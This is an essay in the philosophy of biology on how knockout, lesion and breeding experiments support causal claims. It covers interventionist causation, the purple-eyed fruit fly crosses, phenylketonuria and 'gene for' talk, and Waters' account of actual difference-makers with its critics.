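# Actual difference-making and the choice of comparison in gene knockout and lesion studies

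## What a knockout or a lesion compares

A knockout is an organism in which researchers have deleted or permanently disabled a gene. A lesion is an area of brain tissue destroyed by a stroke or wound in a patient, or by a deliberate operation on an animal. Biologists reason from both in much the same way. They compare what an organism does without the part to what organisms with the part do, and draw conclusions about the part's function.

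A knockout study compares mice that have a gene with mice that lack it. Researchers observe the difference between the two groups, not the gene's contribution on its own. Philosophers say that a factor makes a difference to an effect if changing the factor, with the rest held fixed, changes the effect. The size of the difference depends not only on the gene but also on what replaced it, which other genes the mice carry, how they live, how old they are when tested, and which trait the researcher chose to measure, so two laboratories can delete the same gene without making any mistakes and report different effects.

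### Genes and knockouts

A gene is a stretch of DNA at a particular position on a chromosome, and cells use most of the genes biologists have studied closely as instructions for building a protein. Members of a species often carry slightly different forms of the same gene, called alleles. Flies, mice and humans have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, so an individual's two copies may be the same allele or different ones.

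The wild type is the form with which geneticists compare a mutant. The choice is partly a convention, since the wild type may be the most common form in nature or simply the form in the standard laboratory stock. A phenotype is any observable trait, such as eye colour, growth rate or a behaviour. The genetic background is all the organism's genes other than the one under study. People usually leave the background out of claims like "deleting this gene stunts growth", but whether such a claim is true can depend on it.

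The philosopher Trey Boone describes in *Robustness and Modularity* how researchers make a knockout mouse. They insert artificial, nonfunctional DNA into the chromosomes of embryonic stem cells and raise mice that carry one disabled copy of the gene. They then breed those mice with one another to get some with both copies disabled. Researchers usually compare the knockouts with littermates that have working copies. A knockdown instead reduces the gene's product, usually for a limited time, without changing the DNA. Even when both procedures target the same gene, a mouse that never had the product is in a different state from one that recently lost most of it.

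### Lesions, silencing and stimulation

A lesion is permanent, so experimenters who want a temporary loss use reversible inactivation, in which a drug, cooling, light or an engineered receptor silences a patch of tissue. The animal can then serve as its own comparison, before the silencing and after it wears off.

In microstimulation, an experimenter activates a small group of neurons by passing a weak electric current through a fine electrode. This tests whether extra activity in a region is enough to change what the animal does, whereas a lesion tests whether the animal can manage without the region. Stimulating a region could change the animal's behavior even if the animal can manage without it, for instance if the region's activity reaches the muscles but other regions can produce the same movement.

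### Interventions and contrasts

These experiments all involve manipulation, and one family of theories explains causation in terms of it. In the interventionist version that the philosopher James Woodward developed, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y under some background conditions. The claim can be true even if nobody can carry out the intervention.

"Intervention" has a stricter sense here than "doing something to X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions. First, the intervention must control X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer set its value. Second, it must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Third, nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by such a route. Fourth, the other causes of Y must keep their values, except those on the path from X to Y. A drug trial without a placebo fails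 the second condition, because the experience of being treated may help patients recover even if the drug does nothing.

Real lesions often violate these conditions. Surgery involves an anaesthetic and an open skull, and it may cut nerve fibres that merely pass through the target. Animal experimenters therefore often perform a sham operation on a comparison group, following the same steps without destroying the tissue. Strokes are a harder problem because the vascular disease behind them can also damage other parts of the brain. This violates the third condition, and no sham operation can correct for it.

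For a clean intervention, the encyclopedia entry defines the effect as a subtraction. In background B, the effect on Y of setting X to x rather than x′ is

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B),

where "do" means that the intervention set the value, as opposed to someone merely observing it. (A falling barometer goes with storms, but forcing the needle down brings no rain.) The formula needs two values of X and a background. "Gene A causes growth" supplies only one of the three, and readers fill in the rest, often without noticing. The pair of values is the contrast. The state that stands in for the removed or altered part is the baseline.

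John Stuart Mill described the logic of this subtraction in 1843 as the Method of Difference, in which one finds two situations that differ in only one circumstance and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) illustrates it with a test of a possible antibiotic. The experimenter divides one bacterial culture into samples, adds the compound dissolved in buffer to some and plain buffer to the others, and measures growth. The conclusion follows only if the two sets of samples share every other causally relevant factor. That is a reasonable assumption for a well-stirred culture split just before the test. Littermates in a knockout study are a rougher match, and a patient with a brain injury may have no matching case at all, since nobody tested the patient beforehand.

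### How far a causal relation reaches

Causal relations rarely hold for every value of the cause. Boone's example is a snap mousetrap. A stronger spring makes the hammer snap harder, up to the point where the spring overwhelms the holding bar and the trap stops working. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under some range of interventions on the things it relates. The range can be wide or narrow, and an invariant generalisation can have exceptions. Woodward applies the idea to Mendel's law of segregation, according to which half of an organism's eggs or sperm carry one member of each gene pair and half carry the other. Some populations depart from the rule, but geneticists can still use it to work out how fast natural selection will reduce a harmful allele, and how the answer would change with different starting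 frequencies.

A related notion is stability, Woodward's (2009) term in *Causation in Biology* for whether a relation still holds when background conditions change. Both notions matter for removal experiments. Losing half of a gene's product may have no effect even if losing all of it kills the animal, so a result about complete loss doesn't show what partial loss would do. Complete loss may also kill animals of one strain but leave those of another healthy.

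### Why name one cause out of many

Suppose deleting gene A stops a yeast cell from growing. The cell also needs water, nutrients, a tolerable temperature and many other genes, and losing any of these could also stop growth. It is not obvious why the geneticist is justified in singling out A.

Mill thought, in *A System of Logic*, that strictly speaking no single condition is the cause of an event. If a man eats a certain dish and dies, his constitution, his state of health and perhaps even the weather were also needed for his death. For Mill the real cause is all of these conditions together, and we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them". He complained of the "capricious manner" in which people choose one. When a stone sinks in water, we can equally well say that it sank because of the earth, because it was near enough to the earth, or because it was denser than the water.

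A footnote in the same chapter points to a better answer. Mill imagines Faust and Mephistopheles taking poison together. He grants that someone might then say Faust died because he had a body, while Mephistopheles survived because he was a spirit. In an ordinary poisoning nobody would mention the body, since every possible victim has one. Mill's explanation is that people name the condition their listener may need to hear about. But we can also explain the example without a listener. Faust differs from a spirit in having a body, and from a man who left his glass untouched in having drunk the poison. Once the comparison is fixed, the choice of cause is much less capricious.

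This makes the geneticist's choice look less arbitrary, because the knockout and the wild type grew in the same medium at the same temperature and differ in A. It doesn't settle which contrasts are worth studying, and philosophers still argue over causal selection, the practice of picking out some causes as the ones that explain an effect. Weber, in *Coherent Causal Control*, lists several proposed criteria. One is stability. Another is specificity, which separates causes that allow fine-grained control from causes that act like an on-off switch. A third, due to C. Kenneth Waters, favours causes that vary in an actual population and account for variation there. Elliott Sober has analysed the related problem of when it makes sense to ask how much of an effect is due to each cause.

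### Two genes that can replace each other

Take an invented organism with two genes, A and B. It grows normally if at least one of them is intact.

| Gene A | Gene B | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| deleted | intact | 1 |
| intact | deleted | 1 |
| deleted | deleted | 0 |

If A and B each equal 1 when the gene is intact and 0 when it is deleted, growth is A + B − AB. Deleting A reduces growth by 1 − B, the value with A = 1 minus the value with A = 0. The deletion therefore has no effect when B is intact and eliminates growth when B is deleted. The average loss across the two backgrounds, weighted equally, is 0.5. Geneticists call this dependence of one gene's effect on the state of another a genetic interaction.

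All three numbers are correct answers to different questions. One question is whether the organism ever needs A, and it does, because there is a background in which it fails without A. Another is whether the strain on the bench needs A, and it doesn't, because its B is intact. The third is how much growth is lost on average when A is removed, which depends on the population. If 99 organisms in 100 carry an intact B, the average loss is 0.01. If B is broken in all of them, the average loss is 1, even though A is the same in both populations. The average of 0.5 also describes no individual organism, since each one loses either all its growth or none.

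A knockout in a wild-type background shows only whether A is needed in that background. It would be a mistake to conclude from a null result that A has no role in growth. It would also be a mistake to delete A in a strain that already lacks B and call A essential without specifying that background. A gene is essential if the organism does not survive without it under stated conditions and in a stated background.

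The table does not show whether A contributes to growth in the intact organism. Both genes may be active all the time, or A may support growth alone, with B switching on only when A is lost. The growth figures would be the same in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation describes how a geneticist can test for a backup gene that switches on in this way. The geneticist first holds the backup inactive and varies the main gene, then disables the main gene and varies the backup. If growth depends on the main gene in the first step and on the backup in the second, there are two working routes that the single knockout did not reveal. Measuring B's activity before and after the loss of A would then show whether B had been idle. Biologists often use "redundancy" for both arrangements. It is clearer to reserve "redundancy" for cases in which B can already support growth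 with no change to the rest of the system, and to use "compensation" when the system changes in response to the loss.

### When a deletion seems to do nothing

Knockouts without a visible effect are common, though exactly how common is uncertain. Boone cites a 2012 review in which about 8,200 of some 25,000 mouse genes had an identified phenotype. Roughly 15 per cent of knockouts die during development. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell estimates that up to 30 per cent show little or no evident change; another estimate is 10 to 15 per cent.

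Some of these knockouts seem to have no effect because researchers have tested for too few kinds of effect. In its first few years, the German Mouse Clinic ran a standard set of tests on more than 80 knockout lines and found previously unrecorded phenotypes in 95 per cent of them. Mice lacking the melanocortin 5 receptor, a hormone receptor, had seemed normal in appearance, growth, reproduction and hormone levels. Then researchers made the mice swim for three minutes in an unrelated stress test and noticed that the knockouts stayed wet. Their coats held nearly twice as much water as those of normal mice, because glands in the skin were not working properly.

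Other blanks are probably real. Mitchell argues that genetic networks sometimes reorganise after a deletion, and that this undermines the interventionist method, which requires changing one relation while leaving the others as they were. Boone replies that reorganisation takes time. A spider that has just lost a leg walks badly because its nervous system still sends commands for eight legs, and it recovers as feedback reshapes its gait. An experimenter can therefore see the leg's own contribution by measuring early, before it is mixed with the recovery. This seems right about spiders, but it helps less with an ordinary knockout mouse, which has lacked the gene since conception, so there is no early moment at which to measure.

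### The ways a comparison can vary

An experimenter can therefore keep the target the same and still get a different effect, by changing any of these:

- The alternative state. The wild type might stand against a full deletion, a reduced dose or another working allele. Intact brain tissue might stand against dead tissue, silenced tissue or tissue that a current has driven into unusual activity.
- The background, which for a gene means the other genes, as with B above. For a brain region it means the state of the rest of the brain.
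- The conditions, such as food, temperature or the task in front of the animal. The swimming mice would have gone on looking normal in a dry cage.
- Time. A test minutes after a loss and a test months later can give opposite answers, and a loss before birth is different again.
- The effect measured. A gene may be irrelevant to survival and matter a good deal to growth rate, or to how fast a coat dries.

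## Purple-eyed flies and phenylketonuria: what "a gene for" a trait claims

In February 1912 Calvin Bridges, of Thomas Hunt Morgan's fruit fly laboratory at Columbia University, found a mutant with unusually dark eyes. Wild-type fruit flies have red eyes. These mutants hatch with ruby eyes that darken to a purplish ruby with age, according to the entry *PURPLE* in Lindsley and Grell's (1972) catalogue of fruit fly mutations. Geneticists named the mutation purple and traced it to a gene on chromosome II, one of the fly's four chromosome pairs. They write the mutant allele as pr and the wild-type allele as +.

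The breeding experiments support a claim about what happens when a fly has one allele of pr rather than another. Calling pr "a gene for purple eyes" goes beyond that claim, and is false, if the phrase means a piece of DNA that makes purple eyes.

### The crosses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* describes the basic experiment. Morgan's collaborators mated red-eyed females with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes. A geneticist explaining this result starts by tracing the alleles. Earlier breeding had shown that the mothers carried the + allele on both copies of chromosome II. The fathers must have carried the pr allele on both, because a single + is enough to give a fly red eyes. Each offspring got one copy of the chromosome from each parent, so all of them were pr/+ and had red eyes. Geneticists call pr recessive because it changes eye color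 only in flies that have two copies of it.

In that cross the offspring all look alike, so there is no difference among them to explain. A breeder can produce a difference by mating pr/+ females with purple-eyed males. Each mother passes + to about half her offspring and pr to the rest, while the fathers can only pass on pr. The theory predicts that half the brood will be pr/+ with red eyes and half pr/pr with purple eyes. The two groups hatch in the same bottle, with the same food and temperature. They also differ in other genes, but most of those differences are unrelated to which eye-colour allele a fly received, so they tend to even out over a large brood.

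The exceptions are the other genes on chromosome II, because offspring tend to inherit genes on the same chromosome together. For example, the mutations black and vestigial, which affect body colour and wings, are both on chromosome II. If a mother has both mutations on one copy of the chromosome and neither on the other, about 83 per cent of her offspring inherit one of these two combinations. The other 17 per cent get a new combination, because paired chromosomes sometimes swap segments before the eggs form. This swapping doesn't happen in male fruit flies. So if the pr/+ parent is the father, all his purple-eyed offspring inherit his whole pr-bearing chromosome, and a breeder can't tell from that brood whether pr or another gene on the chromosome changed their eyes. Using a pr/+ mother instead lets the breeder narrow the cause to a smaller stretch of the chromosome, because the swaps separate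 pr from genes farther away.

### What the crosses support

In these flies and under these conditions, having pr/pr rather than pr/+ causes purple rather than red eyes. Waters generalises this into what he calls the difference principle, that differences in a gene cause uniform differences in phenotype "in particular genetic and environmental contexts".

The reasoning assumes only that parents pass copies of the gene to their offspring and that some difference between pr and +, whatever it is, changes the eye colour. Morgan's group could therefore use it without knowing what genes consist of, how cells copy them or what they do. This let the group develop a science of heredity without first explaining how an egg becomes a fly.

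For the same reason, the crosses don't show that this gene makes the eye. Flies have eyes whether they have two copies of pr or none. Making the red pigment alone takes many genes, acting through several branching pathways, as the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg pointed out. The red-eyed and purple-eyed siblings don't differ systematically in those other genes, so the crosses don't reveal the role of those genes.

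Geneticists' naming habits add to the confusion. Morgan's group named genes after the traits of their mutants, so the normal form of the gene called purple helps to produce red eyes.

George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi (1936) later investigated where the difference acts by transplanting the tissue that develops into an eye from purple larvae into wild-type larvae. The transplanted eyes still developed the mutant colour, which suggests that the alleles in the eye tissue itself make the difference. The experiment varied the genes of the eye separately from those of the body, which the crosses could not do because both have the same genes in an ordinary fly.

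### The same allele in other flies

The contrast between pr and + gives a different result in flies that already have another eye-colour mutation.

| Other eye-colour mutation | Eyes without purple | Eyes with two copies of pr |
|---|---|---|
| none | red | purplish ruby |
| vermilion | vermilion | lighter than vermilion |
| scarlet | scarlet | orange |
| brown | brown | reddish brown |
| white | white | white |

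The purple mutation (pr) darkens the eye in a wild-type background and lightens it in a vermilion background. In a white-eyed fly it makes no visible difference, because the white mutation prevents any colour from developing. Clemente reported in 1941 that purple interacts lethally with another mutation, eyeless. If so, it would be odd to call pr a gene for eye colour in those flies.

Age matters as well. Morgan's group could easily tell young purple flies from young flies with another mutation, pink, but as the flies got older, both kinds of eye turned a dark purplish shade and became almost impossible to tell apart.

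The environment can erase a difference in the same way. The German geneticist Erwin Baur studied a red primrose that flowers red when it grows at 15 to 20°C and white at 30 to 35°C. Another race has white flowers at either temperature. A breeder who grew both in a hot greenhouse would see no difference in flower color. If the breeder then moved the red race somewhere cooler, the open flowers would stay white and the new ones would come out red. The red race inherits a way of responding to temperature, and "a gene for red flowers" is shorthand for a difference between the races that appears only at cooler temperatures.

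### Dawkins, Sterelny and Kitcher, and Gifford

In the early 1980s the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins defended "gene for" talk by arguing that there could be a gene for reading, even though reading is a complicated skill that people have to learn. He argued that a geneticist could establish that there was one by finding a mutation that left people unable to read but otherwise normal, for instance because it damaged a small part of the brain. By the ordinary conventions of genetics, the mutant allele would be a gene for dyslexia, and the usual allele at that position would be a gene for reading. Dawkins accepted that this depends on the environment, since the same mutation might have no noticeable effect in a society without writing.

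This argument seems right, but it makes the phrase acceptable by giving it very little content. The discovery wouldn't explain how children learn to read, and hundreds of other genes could qualify in the same way. The argument also depends heavily on the stipulation that the people affected are otherwise normal. A mutation that causes blindness stops people from reading print, but few people would call its normal counterpart a gene for reading.

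The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher stated the convention more carefully in 1988. On their account, a position on a chromosome affects a trait if swapping one allele for another at that position would change the trait in standard environments. This makes the comparison between alleles explicit and rules out complaints based on freak conditions, but it depends heavily on what counts as standard. An ordinary laboratory bottle is a reasonable standard for flies. A standard environment is harder to specify for people, who eat different diets and go to different schools.

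Gifford (1990), in *Genetic traits*, asks why people call only some traits genetic when every trait has both genetic and environmental causes. The main criterion is that a trait is genetic if genetic differences make the difference in that trait within a given population. (Waters calls such causes actual difference-makers.) A second criterion is that the trait must match what the genetic factors specifically cause. This helps with the blindness case, where the mutation specifically causes a loss of sight, and the failure to read is one of many consequences.

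On the main criterion, purple eyes are genetic in Morgan's bottles of flies. The number of legs a person has is non-genetic in most human populations, because nearly everyone is born with two and most of the variation comes from accidents and surgery. This is the right answer to why one person has one leg and their neighbour has two, though it sounds wrong as an answer to why humans have two legs.

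### Phenylketonuria

Phenylketonuria (PKU) is a better test of these accounts than eye colour, because both the gene and the environment can vary in ways that matter. Phenylalanine is an amino acid, a building block of protein, so most ordinary meals contain it. The body uses an enzyme, phenylalanine hydroxylase, to convert the surplus into another amino acid. Children with two disabled copies of the gene for this enzyme can't do that, so phenylalanine builds up in their blood and, if untreated, seriously impairs their intellectual development. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents most of the harm if it begins soon after birth.

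"Gene for" has two meanings here. The gene for phenylalanine hydroxylase is the DNA sequence that cells use as a template to make the enzyme. The gene for PKU is a disabled allele of that gene, and people who use the phrase mean that having disabled copies rather than a working one makes the difference between being ill and being well.

| | Ordinary diet | Diet low in phenylalanine |
|---|---|---|
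| At least one working copy | no PKU | no PKU |
| Two disabled copies | PKU | most of the harm avoided |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the diet is fully effective. Let D be 1 if both copies are disabled and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 for an ordinary diet and 0 for the special one. Then disease = D × P. The effect of having two disabled copies rather than a working one is P, and the effect of eating the ordinary diet rather than the special one is D. Each factor makes a difference only when the other is present. In the invented organism with two interchangeable genes, either gene was enough for growth, whereas PKU requires both factors, so changing either one prevents it.

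In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, ten have two disabled copies of the gene. If everyone eats an ordinary diet, those ten are ill and the other 990 are not. The genetic difference fully accounts for who is ill, so PKU is a genetic disease by Gifford's criterion. If five of the ten have instead followed the special diet since birth, those five are well and the other five are ill. All ten have the same disabled enzyme, so diet accounts for the whole difference among the ten, and by the same criterion PKU is not genetic in this group.

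In the town as a whole, both the gene and the diet now vary. A working copy of the gene would have prevented all five remaining cases, and so would the diet. If all ten follow the diet, nobody is ill, so Gifford's criterion has no difference in the disease to assign to genes or anything else. The disabled alleles remain, and they would matter again for any newborn who missed the diet.

### Is it a contradiction?

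Smith (1992), in *The new problem of genetics*, a reply to Gifford, objects that both of Gifford's criteria are highly relative and lead to contradictory analyses of the same data. PKU seems to fit the complaint. Each of the five untreated people has a genetic disease when compared with the rest of the town, but a dietary one when compared with the other nine people who have disabled copies.

The two verdicts contradict each other only if "genetic" describes the disease on its own. In Northcott's *Genetic traits and causal explanation* it always describes a comparison. Northcott takes an individual's actual trait, such as having PKU, and a contrasting trait, such as being healthy. Then there are two ways to show that the trait is genetic:

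- If the question is about a different genome, the trait is genetic if that genome, in the same circumstances, would have produced the contrasting trait.
- If the question is about a different environment, the trait is genetic if that environment would *not* have produced the contrasting trait.

A child with PKU would have been healthy with an ordinary genome, so the disease is genetic by the genome test. Before the special diet existed, no environment that doctors thought of trying would have made the child healthy, so the disease also passed the environment test. Once doctors could offer the diet, the disease failed that test. The biology of the disease had not changed, but there was now another environment to compare.

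Northcott adds that PKU may now be better described as a genetic disposition, a property that a genome has from conception but that shows only in certain environments. A child with PKU is disposed to become ill on an ordinary diet, much as the red primrose is disposed to produce red flowers in the cool. Mentioning this disposition is informative because most children's genomes lack it.

This seems like a better answer to Smith than looking for a criterion that gives the same verdict in every case. But Northcott has no general procedure for working out which contrast a speaker has in mind, and leaves that to the context of the conversation. If two people argue about whether a disease is genetic without stating their contrasts, there may be no fact for them to disagree about.

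### The case against the phrase

Critics can accept all this and still think "a gene for" is a bad phrase, because a reader may never fill in the missing comparison. *Philosophical Dead Ends*, a review of Dawkins in the Los Angeles Review of Books, makes a related complaint. The reviewer grants that Dawkins doesn't think DNA alone can produce an organism, but objects that he treats everything else, from oxygen to parental care, as a background condition that lets genes have their effects. In PKU, that background would include diet, which turned out to be what doctors could change.

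Northcott imagines a society that refuses to educate red-haired children, who then do badly on school tests. The alleles that cause red hair also cause low scores there, and they satisfy the difference principle. Calling them "genes for low test scores" would be correct by convention but would draw attention away from the discrimination. Northcott replies that any definition based on statistical correlation has the same problem, and that people probably blame the discrimination because of a moral judgment and because they could stop it. Stating the whole comparison, "red hair rather than brown, in a society that denies red-haired children an education," makes it hard to miss that the discrimination needs fixing.

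The usual reply to the critics is that geneticists already state the comparison or take it for granted. Morgan's group explained that they spoke of inherited characters for brevity, and that by factors for eyes or legs they meant differences between factors that show up in those parts of the body. They also reported the food, the temperature and the other mutations in a stock, since they often couldn't reproduce a result without matching them.

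That is a good defence of how geneticists use the phrase among themselves, but it works less well for newspapers and clinics, where readers don't know which population the researchers studied. Gifford concedes part of the problem in the dissertation *Explanation and Causation in Genetics*, calling the population-relative sense of "genetic" "misleading as a representation of the causal processes in the individual".

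The risk is greatest when the reader isn't asking about a difference. Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, separates the question of how a condition such as depression develops in a person from the question of why some people develop it and others don't. A study that compares people with different alleles addresses the second question. Someone who wants to know how depression develops may take "a gene for depression" as the answer, and has no reason to ask what the researchers compared it with.

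## DNA and RNA polymerase: Waters on actual and potential difference-makers

To make a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. An enzyme called RNA polymerase does the copying by moving along the DNA and joining nucleotides, the units of RNA, in the matching order. The cell needs both the DNA and the polymerase to make RNA, but biologists usually say that the DNA determines the RNA's sequence and treat the polymerase as machinery.

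Critics of this habit, especially proponents of developmental systems theory, point out that organisms inherit much more than genes. A dividing cell also passes on internal structures and chemical gradients that development needs. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, discusses the resulting "causal parity thesis", which denies that genes have a special role among the causes of development. Mill raised the same problem of choosing one cause from many in his example of the sinking stone.

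In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) tries to both solve Mill's problem and refute the parity thesis by asking which causes vary. A bacterium makes RNA molecules with many different sequences. The same kind of polymerase copies them from different stretches of DNA, so differences in the DNA account for the differences in the RNA. A defective polymerase would also change the RNA, so the enzyme is a cause of the sequence too, but an ordinary bacterium doesn't contain a mixture of good and defective polymerases.

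### The definitions

Waters starts from Woodward's interventionist idea of a cause and adds a population. X is *the* actual difference-maker for Y in a population if it meets four conditions:

1. X causes Y in Woodward's sense.
2. Y actually varies among the individuals in the population.
3. The relation between X and Y holds across the values that other variables actually take there.
4. The actual variation in X fully accounts for the actual variation in Y.

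X "fully accounts" for the differences in Y when three conditions hold. Individuals with the same value of X have the same value of Y. If an intervention gave everyone the X value that one individual already has, the differences in Y would disappear. And giving some individuals a different value of any other variable Z, chosen from those already present in the population, would not change Y.

*An* actual difference-maker meets a weaker standard. The relation need only hold over part of the range of the other variables, and X need only partially account for the variation in Y. So giving one or more individuals an X value that another individual already has would change Y somewhere in the population. A potential difference-maker is a cause in Woodward's sense that is not an actual difference-maker. The test for an actual difference-maker uses only values already present in the population, so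 RNA polymerase does not pass it just because we can imagine a defective enzyme that no cell contains.

In the fruit flies, the same gene can move between these categories. The table gives the status of the purple gene, pr, as a cause of eye colour in four broods.

| Brood | Eye colours | Status of pr |
|---|---|---|
| All pr/+ | all red | potential difference-maker |
| Half pr/+, half pr/pr | red and purple | the actual difference-maker |
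| pr and vermilion both vary | several colours | an actual difference-maker |
| pr varies, all flies have the white mutation | all white | potential difference-maker |

In the second brood, making every fly pr/+ would make all the eyes red, and making every fly pr/pr would make them all purple. In the third, flies with the same pr alleles can have different eye colours, so pr accounts for only part of the variation. In the fourth, pr varies but there is no difference in eye colour to explain.

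The clause about other variables needs a charitable reading. The pr alleles must affect eye colour through some substance in the eye, and that substance also differs between red-eyed and purple-eyed flies. Intervening on the substance would change the colour, so the clause, taken literally, implies that pr is not *the* actual difference-maker even in the second brood. Waters presumably means to exclude rival causes, not later steps on the path from the gene to the eye.

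### The dial and the switch

Varying causes are harder to rank in animals, plants and fungi. Their cells often cut pieces out of the first RNA copy before using it, and many genes allow several ways of cutting, which is called alternative splicing. The molecules that control splicing vary, and so do the resulting proteins, so DNA is only one of several actual difference-makers. The kind of RNA polymerase also varies in these cells, but Weber points out that this affects how fast a cell makes an RNA, not its sequence.

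Waters replies that DNA is the most specific of the actual difference-makers. Baxter (2019), in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, explains specificity with a refrigerator thermostat. Turning the dial to 2 brings the refrigerator to 2.5°C, turning it to 3 brings it to 5°C, and each of its six settings gives a different temperature. An on-off switch has only two settings. A cause has fine-grained specificity if, like the dial, it has many possible values that correspond closely to many different values of the effect. A few values of the cause may produce the same effect, but one value must not produce different effects on different occasions.

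DNA does very well by this standard. Each position holds one of four nucleotides, so a stretch of ten has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and each would produce a different RNA. The mapping from RNA to protein is not quite one-to-one, because several codons (the nucleotide triplets that cells read) can specify the same amino acid. Even so, as Weber notes, splicing a gene's RNA in several hundred ways gives far fewer alternatives than changing the gene's sequence would.

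A specific actual difference-maker is a cause that varies in the population, accounts for at least some of the variation in the effect, and has this dial-like relation to it. The ranking depends on which variants one counts. Paul Griffiths and colleagues argued in 2015 that actual splice variants can show more specificity than actual DNA variants. Weber answers that this is the wrong comparison, and that Waters had in mind the sequences DNA could have. This keeps DNA first, but it makes an account built on actual variation rely on possible variation.

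Specificity alone doesn't single out DNA, either. Transfer RNAs (tRNAs) are small molecules that match each codon to an amino acid. If an experimenter could change these matches at will, one unchanged RNA message could yield almost any protein of its length, so in principle tRNAs are about as specific as DNA. Waters can exclude them because the matches hardly vary among living things.

### Does choosing the population choose the cause?

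Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, agrees that the gene is the actual difference-maker in the fly bottle but denies that this refutes the parity thesis. Northcott reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Once we have specified an actual difference in a population, the facts settle what its actual difference-maker is.
2. Specifying an actual difference in a population only specifies an effect.
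3. Our interests influence which effect we study, but that doesn't make the identification of its causes a matter of interest.
4. So the facts settle whether a cause is an actual difference-maker.
5. The line between actual difference-makers and other causes often matches the line between "the" cause and mere background conditions.
6. So there is often a real difference in status between causes, and the parity thesis is false.

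Northcott accepts 1, 3 and 5 but attacks 2, because specifying a population also limits which values the causes may take. In the fly case, one cause of eye colour is having one allele rather than another, and a second is having a certain protein available rather than lacking it. The bottle contains both alleles but no flies without the protein, so choosing the bottle excludes the second contrast. On a contrastive theory, the range of values is part of what identifies a cause, so choosing the population selects the effect and also, in part, the cause.

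Waters anticipated the simpler objection that the choice of an actual difference depends on our interests, and replied that this confuses specifying an effect with identifying its cause. His reply doesn't help here, because the effect can be eye colour in two populations where the causes of eye colour vary differently.

A better reply would give up premise 2 and argue that facts relative to a population are still facts. Who is tallest in a room depends on the room, but nobody's interests make that person the tallest. Choosing the population also gives a researcher only limited control over the answer. In any ordinary culture of bacteria, the DNA differs from one RNA product to the next and the polymerase doesn't. To reverse the result, an experimenter would have to assemble cells with different polymerases that all copy the same stretch of DNA, and such populations are rare regardless of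 what anyone chooses to study.

I think Northcott could grant all this, because older theories also give objective answers once someone has fixed the contrasts. Using a population to fix them isn't a new way of ranking causes. Waters is still right that DNA accounts for the differences in RNA sequence in ordinary bacteria, and that biologists who ask about those differences have good reason to cite it. But this gives DNA no higher status for someone asking a different question, such as why the cell makes any RNA at all.

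Cases in which the nucleic acid sequence does not vary raise a related problem, because biologists still give the nucleic acid its usual role. Weber mentions reticulocytes, the precursors of red blood cells, which make only haemoglobin. Similarly, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA containing a single repeated nucleotide to an extract of broken cells. Baxter defends Waters by saying that the relevant population might be the natural one that the experiment represents, where sequences do vary. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but it also helps Northcott, because the defender is now choosing the population that gives the expected cause.

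### Is a knocked-out gene an actual difference-maker?

Suppose a cage holds ten mice without gene A and ten littermates with working copies, and the knockouts are smaller. Gene A is an actual difference-maker for size in this cage because both the gene and size vary among the mice, and giving a knockout a working copy from conception would have changed its size.

In a wild population where every mouse has working copies of gene A, the gene is only a potential difference-maker for size. The mice may differ in size because of food, age or parasites, and the knockout result explains none of that variation. It would be a mistake to infer from the knockout experiment that small wild mice probably have a broken copy of A.

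Waters' account does not rule out treating the cage as a population. In a passage Baxter quotes, Waters writes that biologists typically care about relationships under conditions "actualized in organisms and their environments (or in the laboratory)". A mixed stock is as real as a wild population, even though an experimenter created the variation in it.

Creating variation is also the method's main advantage. No survey of the wild mice would connect gene A with size, because every mouse has the gene. The abstract of *Are Actual Difference Making Causes the Causes that Really Matter?* (2010), a seminar listed by the French research organisation CNRS, compares genetics with behavioural genetics to make the general point that investigators who don't manipulate causes can find only the actual difference-makers and may miss the causes that matter. By deleting gene A, the experimenter turns a potential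 difference-maker into an actual one, in a population where its effect is visible.

But on Waters' account, any manipulation that works produces an actual difference-maker in the population of treated and untreated individuals. In *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing*, a 2018 conference abstract, Baxter argues that for loss-of-function studies, such as knockouts and knockdowns, the account therefore can't separate the manipulations that researchers find illuminating from those that they don't. For example, boiling half the samples in a yeast experiment would make temperature an actual difference-maker for growth, but a biologist would learn very little about growth from it.

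Baxter argues that specificity isn't relevant to explaining loss-of-function results, so it doesn't fill the gap. A complete knockout works like a switch, since the gene is either working or absent. A knockdown can work more like a dial if the experimenter reduces the gene's product by degrees. If biologists always preferred the more specific cause, they should regard knockouts as a crude substitute for knockdowns. But they use both, and some questions require a knockout, such as whether yeast can live without a gene.

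### Natural changes and engineered ones

Weber tries to explain the priority of genes without requiring them to vary in the population. The proposal is that biologists care about what would happen under "biologically normal" interventions. These meet two conditions beyond Woodward's:

- A natural process, such as spontaneous mutation or a copying error, could also bring about the change.
- The organism or cell can continue to live with it.

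Natural mutations constantly alter genes, usually without killing the cell. A change to the tRNAs would alter many of the cell's proteins at once, and the cell would not survive. No natural process swaps in the right tRNA molecules while a single protein is being made and removes them afterwards, though one could imagine such a change. So tRNAs are excluded. Of the remaining causes, which include splicing molecules, the most specific are DNA and messenger RNA, which carries the sequence for a protein. This holds even in a reticulocyte, because its genes could have been different.

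Many knockouts meet the first condition even though they involve artificial DNA. Weber allows technical interventions if a natural process could have produced the same result, and a natural deletion can destroy a gene. The second condition is harder for knockouts to meet, because some kill the animal before birth. Weber makes an exception for lethal mutations, asking us to suppose that something else supplies the lost function. This works for Weber's question, which is how a gene's sequence determines a protein's sequence. It is poorly suited to studies of essential genes, because those researchers want to know what happens when nothing supplies the function.

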